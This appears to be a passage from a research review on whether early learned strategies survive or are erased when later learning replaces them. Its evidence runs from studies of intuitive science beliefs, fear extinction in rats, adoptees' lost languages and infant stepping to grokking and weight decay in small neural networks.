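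Two studies differ on whether more knowledgeable students are slower on counterintuitive statements. In the 2012 study, Scientific American reports, the students with the best overall scores were especially slow on these statements, which is hard to explain if slowness comes from poor learning. But when Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tested 134 students on a different set of statements, those who had taken more science and mathematics courses were somewhat faster on the counterintuitive ones, though the correlation was weak (about 0.20).

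Shtulman and Legare mainly wanted to know whether the delay comes from words that rarely occur together. People hear "alive" more often with "tiger" than with "mushroom". They also tend to agree that cows drink milk because the words are closely linked, although adult cows drink water. The researchers measured how often the subject and predicate of each statement occur in the same published documents. They also had students rate how well each subject fits the intuitive theory, for example whether it moves on its own and has goals. The ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy between statements and 26% of the variation in speed, while word co-occurrence explained 10% and 5%.

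This rules out the simplest version of the word-association account, but the comparison favored the ratings, which came from the same students who took the test. The word counts came from a general database in which subject and predicate appeared together in only 2.1% of documents on average. A better measure of association might have explained more.

*Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) describes a physics problem in which familiarity is easier to control. Adults see a wooden ball and a lead ball and say which is more likely to float. They reliably take longer when the wooden ball is large and the lead ball is small than when the two are the same size. Wood and lead are equally familiar in both cases, and the same rule gives the right answer. Only the size differs, and size matters only to someone still influenced by the idea that big things sink.

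### Whether expertise removes the conflict

Old theories can still conflict with the science people learned decades ago. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) compared 104 students with 48 adults whose average age was 65, using 200 statements from ten fields. The two groups were about equally accurate. The delay on counterintuitive statements was 0.36 seconds for the students and 0.69 seconds for the older adults, so four more decades had not reduced it.

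Older people are slower at most timed tasks, so the near-doubling of the delay doesn't show that the conflict grows with age. The delay was about 10% of the time the students needed for intuitive statements, and about 16% of the time the older adults needed. Much of that difference comes from one field, fractions, where the older adults' delay was over two seconds. Without fractions, the shares are about 9% and 12%.

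Ten of the older adults were science professors. They were more accurate than the others, and their accuracy fell by only 9 percentage points on counterintuitive statements, compared with 13 for humanities professors and 20 for people who were not professors. Counterintuitive statements slowed the scientists by 0.46 seconds, the humanities professors by 0.82 and the non-professors by 0.72. Shtulman and Harrington treat these delays as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. But the scientists' delay was more than a third shorter than either other group's, and with only ten scientists, the study could easily have missed a real reduction. The study does show that a scientific career doesn't eliminate the delay.

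The professors also had to judge statements far from their own work. They came from departments as different as geology, psychology and physics, and the statements covered topics from germs to optics, so a physicist may not have thought about inheritance any more recently than a historian had. In *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) came closer to testing experts on their own subject. They asked students and biology professors to decide as quickly as possible whether various things were alive. The students were slower and less accurate for plants than for animals. The biology professors worked at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had taught for 25 years on average, according to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*. They showed a smaller version of the same effect, and did not do much better than the students on things like clouds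 and rivers.

Even here the match is loose, Shtulman and Young point out, because a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may seldom consider whether a plant is alive. Another possible cause is typicality, since plants may just be less typical living things than animals. Similarly, people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a penguin is, and hardly anyone takes this as the trace of a discarded theory of birds. *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid*, by Rissman and Liu, also describes people as slower and less accurate for natural things such as caves than for artifacts such as slippers. Neither caves nor slippers move, so the childhood link between life and movement can't explain all of the pattern. The pattern is at least not noise, since Rissman and Liu gave the task to 169 Americans twice and found reliable individual differences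 in it.

Time pressure can also bring out errors that scientists would otherwise avoid. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, asked physical scientists to judge explanations that give natural things a purpose, such as the claim that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. Some had to answer within a few seconds, and others had no time limit. The hurried group accepted about 29% of these false explanations, and the unhurried group about 15%. Hurry had little effect on answers to control statements, so the hurried group was not merely saying yes more often or failing to read.

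The scientists accepted fewer false explanations than students did, but humanities scholars did just as well as the scientists, according to a report in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Education of any kind apparently reduces these errors, and training in physical science adds no measurable benefit. That could mean expertise does not change the underlying tendency. It could also mean moss and soil are outside most physicists' expertise, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of expertise.

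### The first answer and its correction

None of these studies shows the wrong answer before the right one replaces it, but eye movements come closer. In 2004, Nicholas Epley, Carey Morewedge and Boaz Keysar used them to study egocentric errors, in which people overlook that someone else sees or knows less than they do. Children make these errors far more often than adults. The participant and a second person, the director, sat on opposite sides of a set of shelves. Some compartments were closed on the director's side, so the director could not see the objects in them. In a typical trial of this kind, the director asks for the small truck while the smallest truck is in a closed compartment, so the director must mean the next smallest.

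Children and adults looked at the hidden object equally quickly, but adults then looked at the intended object sooner and reached for the wrong one less often. Epley and colleagues concluded that adults start out as egocentrically as children but correct themselves faster and more fully.

But the hidden truck was also the best match for the director's words, so a glance at it may reflect normal understanding of the phrase "small truck" more than a failure to consider the director's view. In 2003, Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell used pairs of objects that fitted the words equally well. From the earliest moments, adults favored the object that both people could see, although they still sometimes looked at the hidden one. Julie Sedivy and Aparna Nadig had reported much the same for five- and six-year-olds in 2002. The two-step account is therefore too simple, because knowledge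 of the other person's view influences people from the start, alongside the egocentric reading. On both accounts, the egocentric reading still has some influence on adults.

Shtulman and Young designed two experiments to test whether the right kind of help can prevent the intuitive answer from arising. They reasoned that if help led people straight to the scientific answer, people should become both more accurate and faster, because they would have no intuition to overcome. If both answers still came to mind and help only made people choose the scientific one more often, accuracy should rise but the delay might remain.

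In the first experiment, 100 students judged 480 statements about life and matter. Between statements, one group saw pictures like those in science textbooks, such as force diagrams before statements about weight. Another group saw everyday pictures, such as dumbbells, and a third saw only a cross. The odds of a correct answer were about one and a half times as high with the scientific pictures as with the everyday pictures or the cross. The pictures did not make people faster overall. Correct answers took 1,064 milliseconds for counterintuitive statements and 940 for intuitive ones.

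This experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the scientific pictures did not help significantly more with counterintuitive statements than with intuitive ones. They may have made people more attentive in general. Shtulman and Young doubt this, because the everyday pictures did no harm compared with the cross. But the delay was slightly smaller with the everyday pictures than with the cross (103 milliseconds against 140), which would be unexpected if those pictures had strengthened the intuitive theory.

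The second experiment had a better control. 138 students judged 240 statements, took a tutorial of about seven minutes on either life or matter, and then judged 240 more. The topic they had not studied served as the comparison. The tutorials explained the scientific idea and refuted the common misconception, for example by noting that algae are alive although they don't appear to move on their own. Accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the studied topic rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The gap did not shrink for the other topic, so practice and attention can't explain the improvement.

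The students answered faster in the second half, by 154 milliseconds on average. On counterintuitive statements, they sped up by 166 milliseconds for the topic they had studied and 178 for the other. The extra time they needed for counterintuitive statements fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell for both topics and had begun falling before the tutorial, which suggests that the students were getting used to the task. A Bayesian analysis strongly favored the conclusion that the tutorial itself had no effect on this delay. Elementary-school children who took a shorter version of the experiment also became more accurate but no faster. Their accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the topic they had studied rose from 65% to 75%.

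Shtulman and Young conclude that teaching helps people settle the conflict in favor of science but does not remove it. The result fits that conclusion well, but two other explanations are possible. First, if the tutorial only strengthened the scientific answer, we would expect students to give it faster as well as more often. The tutorial may have had that effect, but the warning about misconceptions may also have made students check their answers more carefully, cancelling out the gain in speed. Second, the statements in the second half had new subjects, so a student who had learned that all matter has weight still had to work out for the first time whether fog is matter. That could take longer than recognizing that a brick is matter, even for someone with no intuitive theory to overcome. The training also lasted only seven minutes, so the experiment shows that people can get better at conflict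 cases without losing the delay, but leaves open whether more practice would remove it.

### Evidence for inhibition

People would answer slowly whether the old strategy still competes with the new one or the new one has to suppress it. Brain imaging has seemed to favor the second explanation. In a 2007 study that Shtulman and Harrington describe, Kevin Dunbar, Jonathan Fugelsang and Courtney Stein scanned students as they watched films of two balls of different sizes falling, either together or with the larger one ahead. Students who correctly judged the first motion natural and the second unnatural still showed increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which psychologists associate with detecting errors and conflict. When physics experts judge electric circuits that look right but could not work, they show more activity than novices both in that region and in the dorsolateral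 prefrontal cortex, which is associated with inhibitory control.

These regions respond to many kinds of difficulty, so their activity does not show what, if anything, the experts are suppressing. A physicist who notices that a circuit can't work has detected an error, and that alone could activate the anterior cingulate. The studies do show that the experts' correct judgments take effort.

A more direct way to test for inhibition is to see whether a strategy becomes harder to use immediately after a person has held it back. Olivier Houdé and Emmanuelle Guichart did this in 2001 with nine-year-olds and a version of Piaget's rows. The children first judged correctly that two rows of different lengths had the same number of items. They then saw a pair in which the longer row did have more, so judging by length would have given the right answer. They were slower on this pair than when a neutral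 problem had come before it. If a stronger rule had merely outweighed the length rule, the length rule should not have become harder to use. The slowdown is good evidence that these children briefly blocked the length rule, although some psychologists attribute such effects to memory of the previous trial instead of inhibition.

Alzheimer's disease shows what can happen when later knowledge becomes harder to use. In a 2008 study, Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon asked patients what it means to be alive. The patients mentioned movement more often than eating, breathing or growing. They rarely named plants as living things, and they tended to judge that the sun and wind were alive but flowers and trees were not. Healthy people of the same age gave biological answers. The patients had no time limit and did well on tests of physical reasoning that made similar demands, so general confusion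 doesn't fully explain their answers. In another study, patients were more likely than healthy older people to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals have water.

Researchers often interpret this as a failure of inhibition, in which the disease leaves patients unable to suppress their childhood theory. But Alzheimer's also damages knowledge. If it weakened what the patients knew about biology and left their intuitions intact, they would fall back on those intuitions even if they had never been suppressing them. The patients' answers therefore fit both a suppressed theory and an outcompeted one. They are hard to reconcile with an erased theory, unless the patients were forming the same ideas afresh.

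In *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, Potvin (2017) reviews the timing and imaging evidence and accepts that one mind can hold several conceptions of the same thing. He advises teachers to stop trying to eliminate misconceptions, since they may not be removable, and to care more about how long a student's change of mind lasts.

### Stored or rebuilt

All of this evidence has the same weakness, because a belief kept from childhood and a mistake made on the spot can look alike. An adult who hesitates over whether the earth goes around the sun may have kept a childhood belief, or she may have just formed the wrong answer because the sun visibly crosses the sky and the ground feels still. Everyday language also encourages such mistakes, as "sunrise" does about the sun and "warm coat" does about heat. An adult who had never held the childhood theory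 might hesitate just as long.

Shtulman and Harrington consider a related possibility, that people hold scattered wrong beliefs and no theory. They reply that the delays appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every field, and that even scientists had them, whose beliefs about nature are presumably not fragmented. Neither point shows that anyone stored a theory in childhood, because wrong answers that come from how things look and feel should also be widespread and affect scientists. Shtulman and Legare's ratings don't settle the question either. A person can call to mind on the spot whether something moves on its own, and this property would predict her hesitation whether she was consulting an old theory or making up a new one. Nor do the egocentric errors settle it, since a person's own view of the shelves is always in front of her.

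The evidence that an old strategy survives is much better for counting. Nobody could work out the sequence of number words, or learn to start from the larger number, just by looking at two digits. So when a ten-year-old who usually remembers that 3 + 5 is 8 goes back to counting, she is using a procedure that she learned earlier and kept. Counting had always given her right answers, so she had no reason to unlearn it.

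Testing for savings, the faster relearning of something once learned, requires a comparison with learners who never had the early strategy. Studies of intuitive theories cannot include such learners, because every adult grew up watching the sun cross the sky. Experimenters can make the comparison by using something arbitrary that only some learners have encountered, such as a tone that once came before a shock or a language heard only in infancy.

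## Unlearning in humans and animals: erasure and inhibition

A rat has no reason to fear a quiet tone until something bad follows it, so an experimenter can know what the rat has learned about the tone and when. In a typical experiment, the rat hears the tone and then gets a mild shock to its feet. After a few pairings, it freezes as soon as the tone starts. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without a shock until the freezing stops. Psychologists call this procedure extinction, and they have long argued over whether it erases the fear or only suppresses it.

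The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, for years the leading theory of such learning, implies that extinction erases. On each trial, the strength *V* of the link between tone and shock changes by

V ← V + α(λ − V),

where λ is 1 if a shock follows and 0 if it does not, and α is the learning rate. (This is gradient descent applied to a single weight.) With α at 0.2, ten pairings raise *V* from 0 to 0.89, and twenty tones without a shock bring it down to 0.01. The rat should then be almost the same as one that never had a shock. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes this prediction as the model's main weakness, because fear that seems to be gone can come back without any new pairing of tone and shock.

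### Four ways in which fear returns

Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues describe four signs that the first learning remains after extinction in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*. In renewal, fear returns when the animal hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction took place. In spontaneous recovery, fear returns after a delay. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal gets a few shocks without the tone. In rapid reacquisition, a form of savings, new pairings of tone and shock bring it back unusually fast.

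The psychologist Mark Bouton has studied renewal since the early 1980s. In a 1983 experiment, he and King taught rats to fear a tone in one chamber, measuring fear by how much the tone stopped the rats from pressing a lever for food. One group then went through extinction, hearing the tone without a shock, in the same chamber. A second group did so in another chamber, and a third had no extinction. All three groups then heard the tone in the first chamber. The rats that had lost their fear in the second chamber were afraid again, much more so than those that had lost it in the first. Both groups had gone through extinction, so the difference came from where it took place. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the chambers in Bouton's laboratory, which differ in location, smell, appearance and feel. *Experimental renewal in human participants*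 reports two experiments in which renewal also occurred in people.

Renewal rules out complete erasure, but the fear might be outcompeted rather than suppressed. Suppose a rat's expectation of a shock is the sum of a value it has learned for the tone and one it has learned for the chamber. When extinction begins in a new chamber, the tone has a value of 0.89 and the chamber has a value of 0. If both values fall at the same rate, the expectation reaches zero when they are about 0.45 and −0.45. The tone has kept half its value, so fear returns when the rat hears it somewhere without the chamber's negative value.

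On this account, the second chamber has become a safety signal, so it should also reduce a rat's fear of other things, such as a light that used to come before shocks. Bouton and his colleagues looked for this effect in the 1980s and found little sign of it. They propose instead that the animal retrieves one of the two things it has learned about the tone, depending on the context. That is closer to suppression, since the old fear has no effect while the animal retrieves the newer memory.

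The other three signs are harder to interpret. Extra shocks may make a rat afraid of the chamber where it gets them, and this new fear could add to any fear the tone still causes. Consistent with this, *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* notes that shocks reinstate fear more effectively when given in the chamber used for the test. The same paper explains spontaneous recovery by supposing that the inhibition learned during extinction fades with time. If the chamber acquires that inhibition, less fear should recover when the test takes place elsewhere, but the paper says that no known experiment had tested this.

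An animal may not relearn a fear quickly even when the original fear survives. In 1986, Bouton reported that after very long extinction, rats learned to fear the old signal again more slowly than they learned to fear a new one. A lasting memory that the signal is harmless would explain the delay. A savings test, which looks for faster relearning, can therefore miss an old behavior if the learner also retains later learning that suppresses it.

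Renewal does not always occur either. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats learned that a signal came before alcohol or sugar. After extinction in a second chamber, their response returned reliably in the original chamber, but only some of the rats responded again in a third. When learning and extinction took place in the same chamber, moving the rats to another did not bring the response back. *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* (2026) reports that the prevalence of renewal after a change of person, place or task was 25% by one criterion and 40% by another.

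### Erasure in very young animals

Very young rats seem to be an exception. In 2007, Jee Hyun Kim and Rick Richardson taught rats aged 16 and 23 days to fear a burst of white noise, then put them through extinction in a different chamber. Back in the first chamber, only the 23-day-olds were afraid again. Extra shocks also reinstated fear only in the older rats. *Effects of Early Life Stress on the Developing Basolateral Amygdala-Prefrontal Cortex Circuit* cites this work as evidence that extinction erases fear until about the end of the third week of life.

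A 16-day-old rat might fail to show renewal just because it is bad at telling chambers apart, so Kim and Richardson also gave rats a drug that weakens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. The drug brought back extinguished fear in the 23-day-olds, as we would expect if inhibition had been holding the fear back, but not in the 16-day-olds. In 2008, they reported further evidence involving the amygdala, a brain region central to fear. Rats need the amygdala to extinguish a fear for the first time, but if they later relearn the same fear, they can extinguish it without the amygdala. Rats that first learned and extinguished the fear at 24 days followed that pattern, but those that did so at 17 days still needed the amygdala the second time, as if the fear were new to them.

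That is fairly good evidence of erasure, though forgetting complicates it. *Early experiences and the development of emotional learning systems in rats* describes how infant rats lose fears quickly even without extinction, so waiting for spontaneous recovery is a poor test at that age. Forgotten infant memories also aren't always gone. In 2018, Axel Guskjolen, Paul Frankland and colleagues marked the neurons that were active while infant mice learned to fear a place. The mice later seemed to have forgotten the fear, but they froze again when the researchers used light to reactivate those neurons.

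Later studies also found infant rats that didn't fit the pattern. Bridget Callaghan and Richardson reported in 2011 that extinguished fear did return in infant rats that had spent time apart from their mothers. In 2017, Kim's group tested 18-day-old rats of both sexes. The females showed renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, but the males showed none. Age alone therefore doesn't determine whether extinguished fear can return.

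In 2009, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues proposed a physical cause for the change. Perineuronal nets are meshes of protein and sugar that form around some nerve cells as the brain matures, and in the amygdala they appear at about the age when extinguished fear starts to return. The researchers injected the amygdalas of adult mice with an enzyme that dissolves the nets. When these mice then learned a fear and went through extinction, the fear did not come back, much as in infants. According to *Perineuronal Nets in the CNS*, the enzyme did not work if the mice had already learned the fear, even when they received it before extinction. The nets therefore seem to affect how a memory forms. *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1* (Poli, Viglione and colleagues, 2023) reports that disrupting the nets genetically also makes fear memories vulnerable to erasure.

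Erasure is not the only possible explanation for these results. According to *The extracellular matrix and perineuronal nets in memory*, several later experiments found that breaking down the nets, in the amygdala or in other regions, weakens the expression of fear itself. An initially weaker fear would be less likely to return after extinction, whether or not it was easier to erase. *A Sweet Talk* adds that renewal depends on the nets. If so, a mouse without them might keep the old memory but be unable to retrieve it. A savings test comparing the trained mice with untrained mice given the same enzyme would help distinguish these possibilities.

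### First languages lost through adoption

Children adopted into another country often suddenly stop hearing their first language, and within months they begin to forget its words. As adults, they usually remember none of it. Studies of these adoptees use people who grew up speaking only the new language as controls.

The first brain-imaging study found no trace of the lost language. In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested eight adults whom French families had adopted from Korea between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees were no better than native French speakers at recognizing Korean sentences among sentences in other languages, or at choosing the Korean translation of a French word. Their brains responded to Korean sentences much as they did to languages the adoptees had never heard. Pallier's group suggested that the second language had replaced the first.

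Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, reached the opposite conclusion. They scanned the brains of young adoptees who had left China at about 13 months old, on average, and had heard only French for more than 12 years since. The participants compared pairs of invented words that sounded like Chinese, according to the American broadcaster PRI (2014). In Chinese, the pitch of a syllable can change a word's meaning. The adoptees processed these pitch patterns with a region in the left temporal lobe, as did people who had spoken Chinese all their lives. French speakers who had never learned Chinese used a region on the right instead.

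The scans show that early exposure to Chinese left a lasting mark, but not whether it is useful. Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), in *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, tested for savings. In 13 sessions over 10 to 12 days, they trained 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea and 29 Dutch adults with no Korean background to tell apart three Korean *t* sounds that Dutch does not distinguish. The Korean words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask" differ only in which of these sounds they begin with.

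Before training, the adoptees identified 38.5% of the *t* sounds correctly and the controls 38.3%. Guessing would give 33%. Halfway through, the adoptees scored 50.6% and the controls 43.7%. By the end, the gap had narrowed, with the adoptees at 53.4% and the controls at 49.7%. The adoptees had passed the controls' final score by the midpoint, but both groups remained far below native Koreans, who scored 96%. The adoptees also led by 46.7% to 38.4% at the midpoint on *k* sounds, which Choi and colleagues had not used in training, so they had kept something more general than a memory of particular sounds.

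Two further studies of Korean adoptees in the Netherlands make it unlikely that learning two languages in succession made them better at learning speech sounds in general. In *Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure*, adoptees learned a Japanese sound distinction no faster than Dutch controls did. In *Enhanced processing of a lost language*, adoptees who had learned the Korean sounds faster were no better than controls at judging whether two Korean consonants were the same or different. The advantage was specific to Korean and appeared in learning to name the sounds, not in telling them apart.

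About half of the adoptees had left Korea at three to five months old, before they could say or understand a word, and the rest at 17 months or later. Surprisingly, both groups had the same advantage. If early exposure left a trace in proportion to its amount, the group that left later should have done better.

Pronunciation gives weaker evidence. In *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017), Korean listeners heard recordings the same participants made before and after training. The listeners identified the adoptees' post-training attempts more accurately than the controls'. The difference was statistically reliable across listeners but not across speakers, so it might not hold in another group of adoptees.

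Much of the disagreement with Pallier's study comes from differences between the tests. Picking out or translating a sentence requires knowing words, which the adoptees had lost, whereas Pierce and Choi tested sounds. Chang, Perrachione and Lim, in *Evidence for preserved phonetic sensitivity to lexical tones in Chinese international adoptees*, found both results in the same nine Americans adopted from China, who were better than other English speakers at recognizing tones but no better at identifying Chinese sentences. However, six of the nine had some later exposure to Mandarin, and the adoptees who knew more Mandarin were better at telling spoken tones apart.

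The timing of the test also matters. If Choi's group had tested the adoptees only before training, they would have found no trace, as Pallier did. A test long after relearning began could also have missed the trace, because the controls were catching up. In a study that Choi and colleagues cite, adoptees who had been learning Korean for about two years heard Korean sounds no better than their classmates. Differences between the tests may not fully explain the different results, since the studies also differ in the participants' ages and, in Pierce's case, in the language. But Choi's participants, like Pallier's, were adults adopted from Korea, and some had left as late as age five. In Choi's participants, at least, Korean had left traces that a test of current knowledge did not detect.

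It is less certain whether these traces are idle or suppressed. Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, recorded the brain activity of Swedish adults adopted from China while they watched a silent film with syllables playing in the background. Without any practice, the adoptees responded more strongly to an unexpected change of Chinese tone than to a change between two Swedish vowels. Chinese speakers showed the same pattern, but native Swedes did not. The tone change also increased the power of alpha waves, a type of brain rhythm, in the adoptees alone. The researchers take this as a sign that adoptees inhibit a distinction that Swedish doesn't need. But alpha waves also accompany attention, so the inference has the same weakness as the imaging evidence that adults inhibit intuitive theories. The recordings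 are much better evidence that sensitivity to the tones survives than that it is suppressed.

### Infant stepping

Newborn babies make stepping movements when someone holds them upright with their feet on a table. At about two months they stop, and most don't step again until they start learning to walk, near the end of their first year. Researchers long thought that the maturing brain made the early reflex disappear.

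In 1984, Esther Thelen, Donna Fisher and Robyn Ridley-Johnson offered a simpler explanation: babies put on fat so quickly in their first two months that their legs become too heavy for their muscles to lift. Babies stepped less when the team added small weights to their legs, and more when held in water, which supports the legs. Thelen and Fisher had already found that babies who no longer step upright still kick in much the same pattern when lying on their backs.

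Neither erasure nor inhibition explains this well. An erased movement would not return as soon as a baby's legs were in water, and there is no obvious reason why a brain that had learned to suppress stepping would stop doing so there. *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* describes the baby's body as masking the movement. The baby has kept the pattern but can't perform it on dry land.

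Philip Zelazo and colleagues had found earlier that babies who practice stepping every day don't lose it, and they attributed this to learning. Thelen answered that practice strengthens the legs. The practice results fit both views, but the effects of weights and water favor Thelen's. However, *The Otteroo* notes that nobody has directly tested the relationship between leg strength and leg weight in infants, because the experiment is hard to design.

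Newborn stepping also seems to contribute to walking. *Development of Locomotor-Related Movements in Early Infancy* cites evidence that children keep the muscle patterns of stepping and recombine them as they grow. In a 2011 study, Nadia Dominici and colleagues found two basic patterns of muscle activity in newborns' steps. Toddlers had both patterns and two new ones.

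## Networks in which a later solution displaces an early one

The clearest evidence that a later solution can displace an early one comes from small neural networks. Researchers can save such a network's weights throughout training, work out what computation the finished network performs, and then look for pieces of that computation in earlier checkpoints. Nobody can trace the extinction of a rat's fear synapse by synapse, but this method gives close to that level of detail for a small network.

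### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022, a network first learns its training examples perfectly but does badly on all others. After a long stretch in which its scores hardly change, it starts to get new examples right too. Memorizing is an early strategy, but it is not a shortcut in this report's sense, because a list of answers is not a simple rule. Almost every example outside the training set is a conflict case for it.

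Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or 30%. Its accuracy on these pairs soon reached 100%. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about step 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

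The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number *k*, it turns *a* and *b* into the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The score is 1 if *c* is the right answer and lower otherwise. With a single frequency *k*, however, the best wrong answers score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wrong answer that scores high on one of these frequencies scores lower on others.

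Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much earlier checkpoints relied on them. For the "restricted loss", they kept only the part of the output that uses the five frequencies. For the "excluded loss", they removed that part and tested the network on its training pairs. Removing the frequencies raises the loss a lot for a network that computes with angles but only a little for one that has memorized its answers, because memorized answers are spread over many frequencies.

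These measures divide training into three phases. In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized the training pairs. The training loss and the excluded loss fell, while the restricted loss and the loss on new pairs stayed high. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the general circuit formed, so the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The ordinary losses on training pairs and new pairs stayed flat. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, the sum of the squared weights and the loss on new pairs both dropped sharply. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup because they think weight decay was removing the memorized answers.

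So for 8,000 steps the network was shifting from memorized answers to computed ones, and its accuracy did not show the change. The general circuit formed well before the network answered new pairs correctly, probably because the memorizing parts were still contributing wrong answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated such internal measures.

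Cleanup may not have erased everything. At the end of training, deleting all parts of the output outside the five frequencies lowered the already tiny loss by 70%. Some residue therefore remained and did slight harm, but it may not have come from memorizing. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay halves an idle weight about every 700 steps, compared with the 23,000 steps estimated earlier for pretraining, so little of an unused memory should survive for long. Researchers could check this with a savings test, disabling the general circuit and comparing how fast the network memorizes its old training pairs with how fast it memorizes an equal number of other pairs.

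### Why the general circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network that already gets every training example right would change its method. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, then converts the scores to probabilities. Even when all its training answers are right, larger logits for those answers make it more confident and lower the loss. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces larger logits from weights of the same total size. Training can therefore reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the less efficient one.

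In this account, grokking needs a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked these conditions in a simulation with two lookup tables, a general one that was right on all inputs and a memorizing one that was right only on the training data. Gradient descent set the strength of each table. When the general table was less efficient, its strength never grew. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the simulated network generalized from the start.

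The general circuit is more efficient when there is a lot of data, because memorizing each additional example requires larger weights, while a general rule already covers it. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the general circuit. As predicted, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits as the dataset grew, and the general ones did not. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some *critical dataset size*. Training with weight decay should end with the general circuit dominant above that size and the memorizing circuit dominant below it.

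The memorizing circuit may not disappear completely, even well above the critical size. In the simulation, this depends on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. Suppose that multiplying all its weights by *m* multiplies its output by m^κ. In a simple network without bias terms, κ is the number of layers. Then an output of strength *s* has a weight-decay cost proportional to

P² · s^(2/κ),

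where *P* is the size of the weights needed for an output of 1. Suppose also that *P* is twice as large for the memorizing circuit as for the general one. If κ is 1, the cheapest way to get a given total output is to take four fifths of it from the general circuit and one fifth from the memorizing one. Memorizing is then outcompeted but still present. If κ is 2 or more, the cheapest way is to use the general circuit alone, and the strength of the memorizing circuit falls to zero.

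### What happens when the data shrink

Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict two effects that they believed nobody had reported. They called the first *ungrokking*. They trained a network on all the pairs until it generalized perfectly, then continued training it on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on the other pairs fell sharply from 100% to nearly zero. The final accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts. Networks usually forget one task because they are learning another, but here every remaining example still agreed with the general rule. The only change was that there were now few enough examples to memorize with smaller weights than the general circuit needed.

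Ungrokking shows that the displacement is reversible and that a network can lose its general solution when the training data no longer support it. It does not show that the original memory survived, because the return to memorizing required further training, during which the network could have memorized the small set of examples from scratch. There may also have been no earlier memory to revive. The first stage used all the data, and Nanda and colleagues found that networks with enough data learn training and test examples together, without first memorizing. To detect survival, an experimenter would have to shrink the data to pairs that the network had once memorized, then compare how quickly it returns to memorizing with how quickly a network that learned the general rule directly starts to memorize.

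In *semi-grokking*, the second predicted effect, the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network ends up with a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly ended with middling accuracy on new pairs, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at that middling level for millions of passes through the data before they generalized fully. The researchers suspect that many of the six would also have generalized fully with more training. Even so, a memorizing strategy can keep affecting a network's answers long after a general one has appeared.

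The efficiency account is incomplete, because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have a similar but weaker effect, which would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks did not grok without some form of regularization, meaning training rules, such as weight decay, that discourage complicated or large-weight solutions.

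### Whether shortcuts lose in the same way

If weight decay displaces memorized answers, it might displace shortcuts too. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that it does. Their theory is about the norm of a network's weights, a measure of their overall size whose square is the sum of the squared weights. They assume that a network can fit its training data with either a shortcut or a solution based on the real features of the task, and that the shortcut needs a larger norm. After the network has found the shortcut, weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until only the better solution fits. The delay is

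T ≈ (1/ηλ) · ln(V_shortcut / V_real),

up to a constant factor, where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and each *V* is the squared norm of a solution. The logarithm appears because decay removes a fixed fraction of the weights at each step. With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and a ratio of 4, the delay is about 1,400 steps. A ratio of 16 only doubles it, but cutting λ to 0.1 makes it ten times as long.

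The theory predicts three regimes. Under weak weight decay, the network learns the shortcut and keeps it. Under intermediate decay, it learns the shortcut first and later abandons it. Under strong decay, its weights shrink too fast for it to fit the data.

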